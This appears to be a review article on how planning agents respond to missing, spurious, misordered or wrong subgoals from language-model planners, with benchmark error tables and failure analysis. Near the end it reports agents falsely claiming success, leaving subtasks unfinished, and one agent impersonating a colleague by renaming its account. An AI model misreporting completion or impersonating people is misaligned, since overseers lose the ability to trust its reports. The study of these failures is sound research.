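# Sensitivity of planning agents to noisy or misordered subgoals written by language models

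## What is a subgoal sequence, and how does an agent use one?

A subgoal sequence is an ordered list of intermediate results on the way to a final goal. Robots, game-playing programs and coding assistants use such lists for tasks that are too long to handle in one go. In many recent systems, a large language model (the planner) writes the list and a separate component (the executor) acts on it. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot making a salad. The planner writes steps such as taking the lettuce out of the fridge, and the executor handles the position of the arm and the forces in its joints.

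Planners make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends a good deal on what the executor does with the list. A small building task makes this easier to follow. An agent in a crafting game has to build an oven, and its plan has five subgoals:

1. fetch a log
2. saw planks
3. dig clay
4. fire bricks
5. build an oven

The agent needs the log to make planks, the clay to make bricks, and both planks and bricks to make the oven. The log and the clay don't depend on each other, so the agent could just as well dig for clay before going to the forest. Of the 120 ways to order these five subgoals, six satisfy every dependency.

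A subgoal can name an action ("saw planks") or a state of the world ("the agent has planks"). *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) uses states. Its plan for cleaning a fridge has four subgoals: the cloth is wet, the agent holds the cloth, the agent is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. A list of states doesn't specify how the agent gets from one to the next, and in this benchmark a search algorithm works that out. States also make each subgoal easier to check, because a state such as "the cloth is wet" is either true or false.

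### Why agents split long tasks

Much of the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. Reward is often sparse, meaning that the agent gets it only on reaching the final goal. In the oven task, an agent that makes planks gets zero reward, the same as one that walks into a wall. According to *A tale of two goals* (2025), an untrained agent rarely or never reaches its goal, and this alone can stop it from learning anything.

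*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a toy problem in which an agent must turn a random row of *n* bits into a random target row by flipping one bit at a time. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the two rows match. The puzzle is trivial for anyone who understands it (flip the bits that differ), but a standard learning algorithm has only the reward to learn from. Forty bits allow more than a trillion rows, and beyond that size the algorithm only ever receives −1, so it has no evidence that any action is better than another.

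Subgoals break up the long stretch without feedback. Splitting a task creates more things to learn, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) acknowledges, but each takes a shorter run of actions. Subgoals also make failures easier to diagnose. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) points out that with a hierarchy, a success or failure traces back to a handful of high-level decisions (five in the oven example), rather than the hundreds of single actions a flat agent would have.

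Robotics adds a more practical reason to use subgoals. Many robot controllers are now vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them mostly on short recordings, which are easy to collect, and the resulting models struggle with long tasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner as a remedy because it strings together the kind of short commands the controller can already handle.

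### The loop between planner and executor

An agent built in layers like this is called a hierarchical agent. *MIRA* (2026) traces subgoals in reinforcement learning back to the options framework, in which one high-level choice starts behavior that lasts for many steps. The robot systems that Hu and colleagues study use a similar loop. The planner takes the task instruction and recent observations and writes one short command. The controller uses that command and the current camera image to produce each movement, until a termination condition returns control to the planner. The planner then uses new observations to write the next command.

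The termination condition can be a fixed timer, a detector that judges whether the robot has done what the command asked, or the planner's advance estimate of how long the command should take. *HERAKLES* (2025) combines the first two, ending a subgoal when the agent achieves it or when a set number of steps runs out. Without the step limit, the agent would pursue an impossible subgoal forever.

A single language model can be both planner and executor. *HiPER* (2026) does this with a prompt template that separates choosing a subgoal from choosing an action.

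Open-loop and closed-loop execution differ in how often the planner can revisit its plan. Wang and colleagues define a closed-loop planner as one that writes an initial plan and then at least one more, using updated information about the robot and its surroundings. An open-loop planner writes only the initial plan. If the agent drops its log in a river, the next subgoal under open-loop execution is still "saw planks", while a closed-loop planner has a chance to add "fetch another log".

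This distinction depends on whether the plan is revised. A robot arm that constantly adjusts its grip is still doing open-loop planning if no planner ever revises the list of subgoals it follows. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "open-loop" more strictly, for an agent that sees a single initial observation and then runs a fixed series of actions without feedback.

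Wang and colleagues argue that open-loop execution is hard in the real world because language models sometimes write wrong plans, the executor can fail even when the plan is correct, and the surroundings change. Most of the closed-loop systems they reviewed replan either after every action or only when an action fails. A new plan can also keep part of the old one. In the web agents described in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a language model judges after each attempt whether the agent has met the current subgoal. If the attempts keep failing, the agent either continues from the last subgoal it met or discards the list and writes another.

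### Three ways a plan reaches the executor

**As a command to a trained policy.** A goal-conditioned policy chooses an action from both the state and a goal, whereas an ordinary policy uses only the state. *ACDC* (2026) writes a goal-conditioned policy as π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given state *s* and goal *g*. The same policy can fetch logs or dig clay, depending on the goal. During training, the reward is usually 0 if the result lies within a small tolerance of the goal and −1 if it doesn't. After training, the planner gives the policy one subgoal at a time. Names for the planner and policy vary, and Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, call them a manager and an employee.

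In the formulation of Hu and colleagues, the planner receives the overall task, but the controller receives only its current observation and its current command. When the task is to build an oven, the controller therefore has no basis for rejecting a subgoal that doesn't help to build one.

A subgoal sequence can serve as **guidance during training**, when the executor is still learning and the plan changes what it learns from. One method is reward shaping, which *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) describes as replacing a sparse reward with denser signals. For the oven, the agent could get a small bonus for planks and another for bricks. *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives such bonuses from an ordered list of subgoals that a language model writes. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes a related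 system in which a language model produces both a multi-stage plan and a reward for each stage.

The other method takes subgoals from demonstrations. *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a technique that uses successive states from an expert's recording as goals for the low-level policy, which learns what actions lead from one state to the next. Training quality then depends on where the subgoals fall in the recording.

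With reward guidance, the trained policy can run without a subgoal list. A bad subgoal does its harm during training, by changing which behaviors the agent learns. If the bonuses are added to the original reward, the agent is still rewarded for an actual oven, so it has at least some incentive to depart from a bad plan.

A subgoal sequence can be given as text in the context of an agent that is itself a language model. The agent reads the plan along with the task description, then repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result (a pattern known as ReAct). Coding agents, for example, often have standing instructions that contain a plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan "advisory" because nothing enforces it. The model chooses each action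 based on everything in its context, so the plan may lose its influence as error messages and file contents accumulate.

Software around the model can make a plan much more like a command than advice. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish two setups. In one, a general-purpose ReAct agent receives the plan as context and can depart from it. In the other, a router passes the task to an executor built for that type of plan, such as one that follows a fixed list from start to finish without replanning. The second setup enforces the plan, though it still consists of text and language models.

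These arrangements need separate treatment because they can respond differently to the same error, such as "dig sand" in the oven plan where "dig clay" should be. A trained policy that receives this as a command will dig sand, and a good policy will do so efficiently. A learner that earns a bonus for sand may waste much of its training on sand, though it could still find clay by chance and learn that clay leads to an oven. A language-model agent has "build an oven" in its input and was probably trained on a lot of text about bricks, so it might dig clay anyway, or it might follow the list. These possibilities follow from the designs, and only experiments can show how often each one happens. But they differ enough that a robustness figure from one kind of executor doesn't transfer to another.

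### Four kinds of plan error

A plan can go wrong in four basic ways, and the oven plan has room for all of them.

| Error | Definition | The oven plan with this error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | A subgoal the task needs but the plan leaves out | fetch a log, saw planks, fire bricks, build an oven |
| Spurious step | A subgoal in the plan that the task does not need, whether harmless or harmful | fetch a log, saw planks, burn the planks, dig clay, fire bricks, build an oven |
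| Misordered step | A needed subgoal placed before something it depends on | fetch a log, saw planks, fire bricks, dig clay, build an oven |
| Wrong-content subgoal | A subgoal in the right place that names the wrong object, quantity or location | fetch a log, saw planks, dig sand, fire bricks, build an oven |

Real plans often contain several errors at once. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) describe *VerifyLLM*, a system that checks robot plans before execution, and give the example of an eight-step plan for making tea that never adds tea to the water. The robot looks at the timer, heats the water, gets a cup ready, pours, sweetens, stirs, pours again and serves.

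The boundaries between the four depend partly on how researchers count mistakes. Grigorev and colleagues count missing and extra actions by comparing the set of actions in a plan with the set in a reference plan. Writing "dig sand" in place of "dig clay" therefore counts as one missing action and one extra action, although a person would call it a single mistake. Taken literally, the measure also does not count the second "pour tea", because a set holds each action only once.

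Li and colleagues run the actions in a simulator instead of using a reference plan. They detect a missing step when an action's precondition doesn't hold, as when the agent tries to take something out of a closed box. They detect an additional step when an action's goal is already met, as when the agent tries to open the box a second time.

Spurious steps vary most in how harmful they are. The added steps in Li and colleagues are mostly redundant, and an agent that picks flowers on the way to the clay pit loses only a little time. *APTBench* (2025) instructs a language model to damage correct procedures, and the additions it asks for are counterproductive, dangerous or in conflict with other steps. Burning the planks belongs in that group. The "added steps" reported in two studies can therefore do quite different amounts of damage.

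Wrong content can be hard to spot because the plan's structure stays the same. *GNNVerifier* (2026), which deals with plans that chain software tools, counts a wrong tool separately from a missing one. Wrong quantities are even harder to spot. If the oven takes four planks and the plan says "saw one plank", the subgoal is in the right place and names the right material, so a checker that tests only for planks will pass it.

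Order needs the most care, because subgoals can often be reordered without harm. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of household tasks containing the sorts of mistakes that people with cognitive impairments make. It labels a reordering as an error only if it breaks a required order, such as stirring before all the ingredients are in. By the same rule, an agent can dig the clay before or after fetching the log, but firing the bricks before digging the clay is an error. The benchmark also labels a step as missing only once the task ends, since the person might still do it. Similarly, an observer who watches the agent fire bricks without clay can't tell whether "dig clay" is missing or merely late until the plan runs out.

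## What errors do plans written by language models contain, and how often?

Language models leave out necessary steps much more often than they put steps in the wrong order, at least in household tests where a simulator checks the plan. The reported share of plans with any error ranges from about 3% to nearly all, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count as an error.

### What a simulator check found in 2024

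Li and colleagues tested 18 language models in two simulated households, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Tasks average about nine actions in VirtualHome and about fifteen in BEHAVIOR, whose simulator also checks preconditions more strictly.

The simulator records an affordance error if the object doesn't allow the action, such as opening something that can't be opened. If a precondition doesn't hold, the cause is either a missing step or a wrong order. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a similar scheme in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*. They count the failure as an ordering error if the precondition holds at some other point in the plan, and as a missing step if the plan omits the action that would satisfy it. Telling the two apart therefore requires checking the whole plan, not only the steps before the failure.

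On BEHAVIOR, 53% of GPT-4o's action plans ran to the end. Missing steps stopped 36% of the plans and ordering errors stopped 9%. On VirtualHome, missing steps stopped 15.1% and ordering errors stopped 0.3%. Llama 3 70B made ordering errors in more of its BEHAVIOR plans than GPT-4o did (15%), but it left out steps more often still (38%).

The same models also wrote lists of subgoals, and a search algorithm filled in the actions between them. Each list could lead to several action sequences, and Li and colleagues kept the best score among them. Despite this advantage, subgoal lists mostly did no better than action plans on BEHAVIOR. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote action plans that ran to the end 91% of the time, against 62% for its subgoal lists. Steps were missing from 25% of o1-preview's lists and 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while 5% and 11% had ordering errors. Models therefore still omit steps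 when asked for subgoals instead of actions.

In VirtualHome, the error was instead an additional step, which appeared in between 12% and 25% of the subgoal lists from each of the seven models with a detailed breakdown, often because a subgoal was already true at the start. These steps did little harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 24.6%, and 92% of its lists still ran to the end.

Li and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to the way people write. People write "put the turkey on the table" without mentioning the plate. Models trained on such text omit steps such as having a seated agent stand up before it does anything else.

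The models in that study are now old, but the test is still used. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* builds on it, and a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference reused the test's four modules, according to the *EAI Report*.

### Safety steps are easier to misplace

Son and colleagues tested 13 models on about 400 household scenarios with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks for a toasted sandwich, but the sandwich is still in flammable wrapping. A good plan removes the wrapping before toasting the sandwich. The best model, o1, produced a safe and complete plan in 44.75% of scenarios.

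The error breakdown separates conventional actions, such as grasping an object, from new actions the researchers defined for particular hazards, such as unwrapping foil. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Kind of action | Missing step | Wrong order | Additional step | Affordance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 24.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | New | 9.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 3.75 |
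| o1 | Conventional | 24.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| o1 | New | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 32.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | New | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Conventional | 37.00 | 0.00 | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | New | 5.25 | 6.75 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

The breakdown labels the first model "gpt-4", but its totals match the results for GPT-4o. Adding the two rows for each model gives its total, so GPT-4o left out a step in 33.25% of scenarios. These are percentages of scenarios, not of actions, so the larger numbers for conventional actions don't show that these actions are harder to plan. Plans probably contain many more of them.

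Ordering errors occur almost entirely on the new actions. On these actions, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B all made more ordering errors than missing-step errors (3.50% against 2.25% for Qwen2.5-7B). The differences are only six, eight and five cases, respectively, in about 400 scenarios, so a second test could easily change which error is more common. There is stronger evidence that ordering errors are concentrated on new actions, since Qwen2.5-72B made about 27 on those and none on conventional ones. Perhaps the models' training text contains many descriptions of picking things up and putting them down, but the models have to infer from the situation when to unwrap a sandwich.

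The table also records only one outcome per scenario, even when a plan both omits a step and swaps two others. Ordering errors may therefore be more common than the table shows, especially in weak models that omit many steps.

*IMBench* (2026), a test of robotic manipulation, compares how well models understand a physical problem with how well they plan for it. Scores drop most between understanding and planning in tasks that need correctly ordered actions. In the slide-catch task, models scored 88–95% on understanding, but most failed completely at planning. Their plans lacked timing and tracking steps, so the failures were partly due to omission rather than order.

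*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* offers a possible reason for the omissions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Some are about a single action, such as whether the agent can perform it now. Others are about landmarks, the intermediate conditions that every successful plan must meet. "The agent has clay" is a landmark in the oven task, so finding landmarks is close to listing the necessary subgoals.

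The researchers compared statistical models of the answers. The one that best balanced fit against simplicity had two separate abilities, with the chance of a correct answer given by

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.18. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability that governs questions about single actions, but hardly changed the one that governs questions about landmarks and whether a state is reachable.

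That would fit with planners that write correct steps but leave out a necessary one. But Huang and colleagues asked models about landmarks instead of counting omissions in plans. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may not have this weakness.

### Errors in plans for using software tools

Household simulators cover a narrow range of work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 domains, with inputs that include text, images and video. In 1,109 of the cases, the model receives a request and a set of software tools and must write the whole plan before acting. A language model then judges the plan, using a reference solution as a guide.

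The judge checks for six types of error, and one plan can have several. The table gives the percentage of complete plans with each.

| Error type | What it covers | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal understanding | Misreads what the user wants | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out a required subtask | 2.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 33.5 |
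| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4 | 16.7 | 24.4 | 43.7 |
| Logic | Has a bad order, a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Tool use | Misunderstands what a tool does | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| Hallucination | Invents facts or results | 3.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| **Correct plans** | | **74.5** | **71.3** | **64.1** | **19.5** |

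GPT-5 makes far fewer errors than GPT-4o in every row except the first, where both make few. GPT-5's most common error is breaking a constraint, which is often unrelated to the order of steps. For example, a plan to book a flight under $300 could include every step in the right order and still choose a $400 ticket.

The table can't show whether omissions still outnumber ordering errors in strong models, because its categories don't separate the two. Omitted subtasks count as incompleteness, but omitted prerequisites and misordered steps both count as logic errors.

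In a further 900 cases, the model is given a partly completed task, including the results of earlier tool calls, and has to produce the next one to three actions. GPT-5 got 77.4% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro got 80.1%. Logic errors were the most common type, at 16.3% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. These cases differ from the ones used for complete plans, so comparing the percentages directly is risky. Sun and colleagues also compared the two settings on 300 matched cases and found that complete plans were harder.

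Adding between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones reduced GPT-5's share of correct complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%. When GPT-5 planned only the next few actions, the share fell less, from 85.3% to 78.7%. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance has more chances to pick a wrong tool and gets no feedback that could reveal the mistake.

Sometimes a model should decline to plan. When researchers removed a tool the task needed, GPT-5 declined in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%. When the request lacked necessary information, the figures were 40% and 19%. If a model plans anyway, an executor could receive sensible-looking subgoals for a task that can't be completed with the tools available.

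The strongest models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Current models on classical planning tests

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that language models have become much better at planning since several influential studies argued that they couldn't plan reliably even in simple puzzles. The study tested models, without tools, on 360 newly generated tasks in PDDL, a formal language that states the preconditions and effects of every action. A program checked each plan and accepted any valid one, whatever the order of its steps.

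The comparison includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced all names with random strings, so that a model couldn't use the meaning of words like "truck" or "load".

| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
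| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any conventional planner in the comparison. It failed 115, about a third, but many tasks in the comparison are enormous, so this failure rate may not apply to everyday plans. The block-stacking puzzles have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed a thousand steps. The puzzles in PlanBench, an older test, have at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps.

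Results also vary by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in the Spanner domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the best conventional planner solved 34. Performance dropped slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and much more for GPT-5 when the tasks used random names, which shows that models still benefit from familiar words.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini 3 Flash solved between 96.8% and 99.2% of PlanBench problems, depending on the task, with no outside planner. GPT-5.4 solved between 7.3% and 49.3%. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks, so GPT-5.4's low scores more likely reflect how the researchers ran or graded it than a limit on the model's ability. Either way, a single failure rate for "frontier models" would hide a wide spread.

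Classical tests also spell out every precondition, which makes omissions easier to avoid. The *SIMMER* benchmark (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) does not. Models must write complete action plans for 100 cooking tasks described in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 made at least one error in 87% of its plans, Gemini 3 Flash in 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 89%. The three open-weight models tested made errors in 99% or 100% of their plans.

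### Why the counts differ

The cooking figures are so high partly because the simulated cook can hold only one thing at a time. Models often wrote plans in which the cook grabs an egg while still holding a bowl. A person would barely notice this, but the simulator counts it as a failure. Characters in VirtualHome have two hands, so the same plan might pass there. The number of missing steps in a plan depends on how much detail the simulated world requires.

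Most simulators report an error only when an action can't run, so they miss many errors. If a cook slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same board, every action runs but the salad is unsafe. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure, and their simulator checks for such failures by tracking contamination and inspecting the kitchen after the last step. Some come from a missing step, such as leaving out the baking powder or never switching off the stove. Others come from misordered steps, as in one plan where the cook handles raw bacon and then bread with unwashed hands. Handling the bread first would have avoided the problem.

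Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 74 contained an error that blocked an action. A check for blocked actions alone would have passed the other 26, but half of those (13) had latent failures.

Comparing a plan with a reference can instead overcount errors, because some differences do no harm. If the reference for the oven task fetches the log first and the model's plan digs the clay first, a position-by-position comparison marks the first three subgoals as out of place, even though the plan works in a simulator. The set-based comparison that Grigorev and colleagues use for VerifyLLM ignores order, so it finds no error here, but it would also miss a plan that fires the bricks before digging the clay.

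Using a language model as a judge falls between these methods. Sun and colleagues tell their judge not to count a departure from the reference as a logic error if the alternative is workable. La Malfa and colleagues ask their judge whether a plan corresponds to the reference solution, which could lead it to reject valid plans that differ from it. A judge can also miss an unmet precondition that a simulator would catch.

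Studies also differ in how many errors they count per plan. Son and colleagues record one outcome per scenario, whereas Lu and colleagues count every failure and find an average of 2.86 per GPT-5.4 plan. A model that makes many mistakes in a few plans looks better than one that makes a single mistake in most plans if each scenario gets one outcome, but counting every failure can reverse that ranking.

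The error rate also depends on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues added a few examples of latent failures to the prompt, GPT-5.4's share of error-free cooking plans rose from 13% to 32% on the same tasks in the same simulator.

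## How does one faulty subgoal damage the steps after it?

A faulty subgoal mainly harms the steps that depend on it. In the oven plan, an agent that fails to saw planks can still dig clay and fire bricks, but it cannot build the oven. If it fails to fetch the log, it can make neither the planks nor the oven. The damage also depends on whether the executor stops, tries again, moves on or asks for a new plan when a step fails.

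### Why "shuffled" is not one level of damage

The log has to come before the planks, the clay before the bricks, and the oven last. The two pairs can interleave in six ways, which gives the six workable orders. Planning researchers call a set of required orderings like this a partial order. In *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011), a partial-order plan is valid only if every full ordering consistent with it works.

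A single partial order can represent exponentially many full orderings, as *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) points out. A task with five such pairs and a final step has 113,400 workable orders out of about 39.9 million possible ones, so the workable share falls from 1 in 20 for the oven to 1 in 352. Randomly shuffling all the steps of a long plan will almost certainly break it.

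A smaller change, such as swapping two neighboring steps, may do no harm, depending on which correct plan it starts from.

| Steps swapped | From "log, planks, clay, bricks, oven" | From "log, clay, planks, bricks, oven" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Fails: planks before log | Works |
| 2 and 3 | Works | Works |
| 3 and 4 | Fails: bricks before clay | Works |
| 4 and 5 | Fails: oven before bricks | Fails: oven before bricks |

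One random swap of neighbors breaks the first plan three times out of four and the second only once in four, even though both plans start out correct and a test could describe the damage to each in the same way.

The executor affects the outcome as much as the shuffle does. Suppose that every subgoal succeeds when its preconditions hold, and that the executor tries each subgoal once and skips any it can't do. Of the 120 possible orders, 6 let it complete all five subgoals, 24 let it complete four, 60 three and 30 only two. An executor that stops at the first blocked subgoal completes none in 72 orders, because those start with planks, bricks or the oven. If the executor instead returns to the top of the list and retries the unfinished subgoals, it builds the oven from any order within three passes.

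The number of broken dependencies doesn't determine how many subgoals fail either. The order "oven, log, planks, clay, bricks" breaks two dependencies, but an executor that skips blocked steps still achieves four subgoals. "Planks, log, clay, bricks, oven" breaks only one, but the same executor achieves three, because the missing planks also block the oven. A coding agent that reads a reordered plan as text could restore the order before starting.

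### Five routes from a bad subgoal to a later failure

After a failure, an executor or planner can retry the same subgoal, skip to the next one, or replan the rest of the task. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) matches the response to the type of failure: a retry may suit a reversible execution error, while repeated ineffective actions may call for a new plan. An agent that has lost progress may need to restore an earlier state and then replan.

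The table applies the three responses to five ways in which damage can spread through the oven plan.

| Route | Example | Does retrying help? | Does skipping help? | Does replanning help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmet precondition | "Fire bricks" comes before "dig clay" | No, there is still no clay | Only if the agent returns to the bricks later | Yes, if the planner learns that clay is missing |
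| Unfamiliar state | A digging policy that trained with an empty pack arrives carrying planks | Rarely, if the state stays the same | No, the oven needs the clay | Only if the new plan restores a familiar state |
| Used-up resource | The agent burns its planks | No | Only before the planks burn | Only if the agent can get another log |
| Endless wait | "Dig sand" where there is no sand | No | It ends the wait, but the bricks still need clay | Yes, if the new plan asks for clay |
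| False completion | The agent has no clay, but a detector marks "dig clay" as done | It could, but nothing triggers a retry | No, the agent has in effect skipped the step already | Only once something reveals the mistake |

A faulty subgoal probably damages later steps most often by leaving their **preconditions unmet**. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated four models on problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. The most frequent failure was an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Some agents could have inspected the state before acting but didn't.

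Retrying works only for some errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates transient errors, such as a dropped connection, from fixable ones, which require the agent to change a value before it calls the tool again. Firing bricks without clay resembles a fixable error because repeating the same attempt won't help. But here the agent has to add a step rather than change a value, and it can't do that with a fixed list.

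**Unfamiliar states** can make an executor fail even when every precondition holds. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated kitchen tasks that chain three skills, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bowl in a cabinet. Each skill has its own policy, trained on demonstrations that start from a standard scene. In a chain, each policy after the first starts from whatever scene the previous skill left behind.

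On the ten hardest chains, the policies succeeded 79% of the time on average when they started from their standard scenes. When the robot ran the skills in sequence, it completed the first in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. The researchers chose these chains because the robot completed each at most 30% of the time. Across all 20 chains, its completion rate was 28.6%.

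To find the cause of the failures, Wagh and colleagues had the simulator reset parts of the scene whenever the robot got stuck. The robot completed 9.8% of chains with no reset, 13.2% when the simulator reset only its arm to the starting position, and 51.8% when the simulator also restored the drawers and other displaced objects. The robot was failing because earlier skills had left objects out of place, such as a drawer left open.

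Retrying therefore helped little, raising success from 7.6% to 12.9%, while a learned system that closed the drawer and resumed reached 26.5%. But restoring the scene can lower success when the next skill operates the drawer itself, because closing the drawer undoes useful work. On one such chain, success fell from 32% to 21%.

A spurious "open the drawer" subgoal would leave the same open drawer, though nobody corrupted a plan in this experiment. Even a seemingly harmless reordering might cause a failure, since a policy that has only dug clay with an empty inventory may fail when it is carrying planks. The crafting agent in SCOPE, from Lu and colleagues, could likewise end up with an inventory it never held during training.

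A step can also disrupt the next one by leaving the robot's body in a bad position. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot had to crouch, walk to a box and push it. In three of the five failed real-world trials, the robot finished crouching with its head turned away and never brought the box into view. It had no skill for turning to look for the box, which could have let it recover.

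**Used-up resources** can make the goal impossible. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) models this with a list of resource counts, **s**. A rule consumes resources **u** and produces resources **v**, so

**s**ₜ₊₁ = **s**ₜ − **u** + **v**

and the agent can apply the rule only if it has at least **u**. Suppose the agent has one batch of planks, one batch of clay and no logs. Burning the planks consumes one batch and produces nothing useful. Without another log, no rule can bring the planks back, so every continuation of the plan fails, including a perfectly ordered one.

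Software agents can sometimes return to a saved state, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own information from the state of the world. Software can always delete recent text from the agent's context, but it may not be able to undo the agent's actions in the world. For example, if a language-model agent burns its planks and the text recording this is deleted, the planks are still gone and the agent has no record of why.

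An agent that pursues a subgoal it can't reach can wait endlessly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague and waits. For the remaining 81 turns, it reports that it is still waiting.

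A time limit can end such a wait. The agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) abandons a subgoal after a set time and looks for another way to satisfy the task. If the task is to reach either a magenta region or a place where blue and green overlap, and no such overlap exists, the agent can switch to magenta. The oven task has no alternative to clay, so an agent that abandons "dig sand" will still fail at "fire bricks" unless a planner changes the list. If the time limit is too short, the agent abandons subgoals it could have reached.

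A false completion signal makes a correct plan behave like one with a missing step. Hu and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the output of the detector that signals to a robot's planner whether the current command is complete. They used flip probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, the robot did slightly better than with no flips. At higher rates, false "completed" signals hurt performance drastically, while missed completions hurt it moderately.

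A missed completion usually did little harm because the next check could still catch it. Hu and colleagues caution that a real detector might miss the same completion many times in a row, for example because something blocks the camera. The robot would then keep working on a command it had already carried out.

Recent models often make this mistake even when no one has corrupted a detector. *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark of robot control by AI agents, measures how often agents that switch from one named subtask to another leave the first unfinished. The rate ranged from 32% to 75% across six combinations of model and set-up. A model called Fable had the lowest rate, but it reached 59% with a different set-up. Of the episodes that agents ended believing the task was complete, between 33% and 63% were unsolved.

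*HiPlan* (2025) reports the same error in a text-based household game, where an agent sometimes misjudges a milestone as complete and moves on. This can be hard to avoid if the text doesn't reveal, for example, whether an object has cooled. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of falsely claimed success, 79%, in one of the paper's two benchmarks. The model often used its reasoning to justify the claim instead of checking it. That result concerns whole tasks, but an agent could plausibly make the same mistake about a subgoal.

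### How failures compound

If an agent has a 95% chance of achieving each of five subgoals, and the chances are independent, it achieves all five with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

If a fault lowers one subgoal to 50%, the result is

0.95⁴ × 0.50 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

One weak subgoal reduces the clean score by 47%. The product is the same whichever subgoal is weak, but a failure at the last step wastes more work than a failure at the first.

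Retrying raises the plan's chance of success if each attempt is independent of the last. One retry at every subgoal would then raise the success rate of a 50% step to 75% and that of the whole plan from 41% to 74%. But if the weak subgoal fails in half of all runs because there is no clay nearby, the retry will fail in those runs too.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Departures from this baseline can show whether the risk rises or falls as the agent works.

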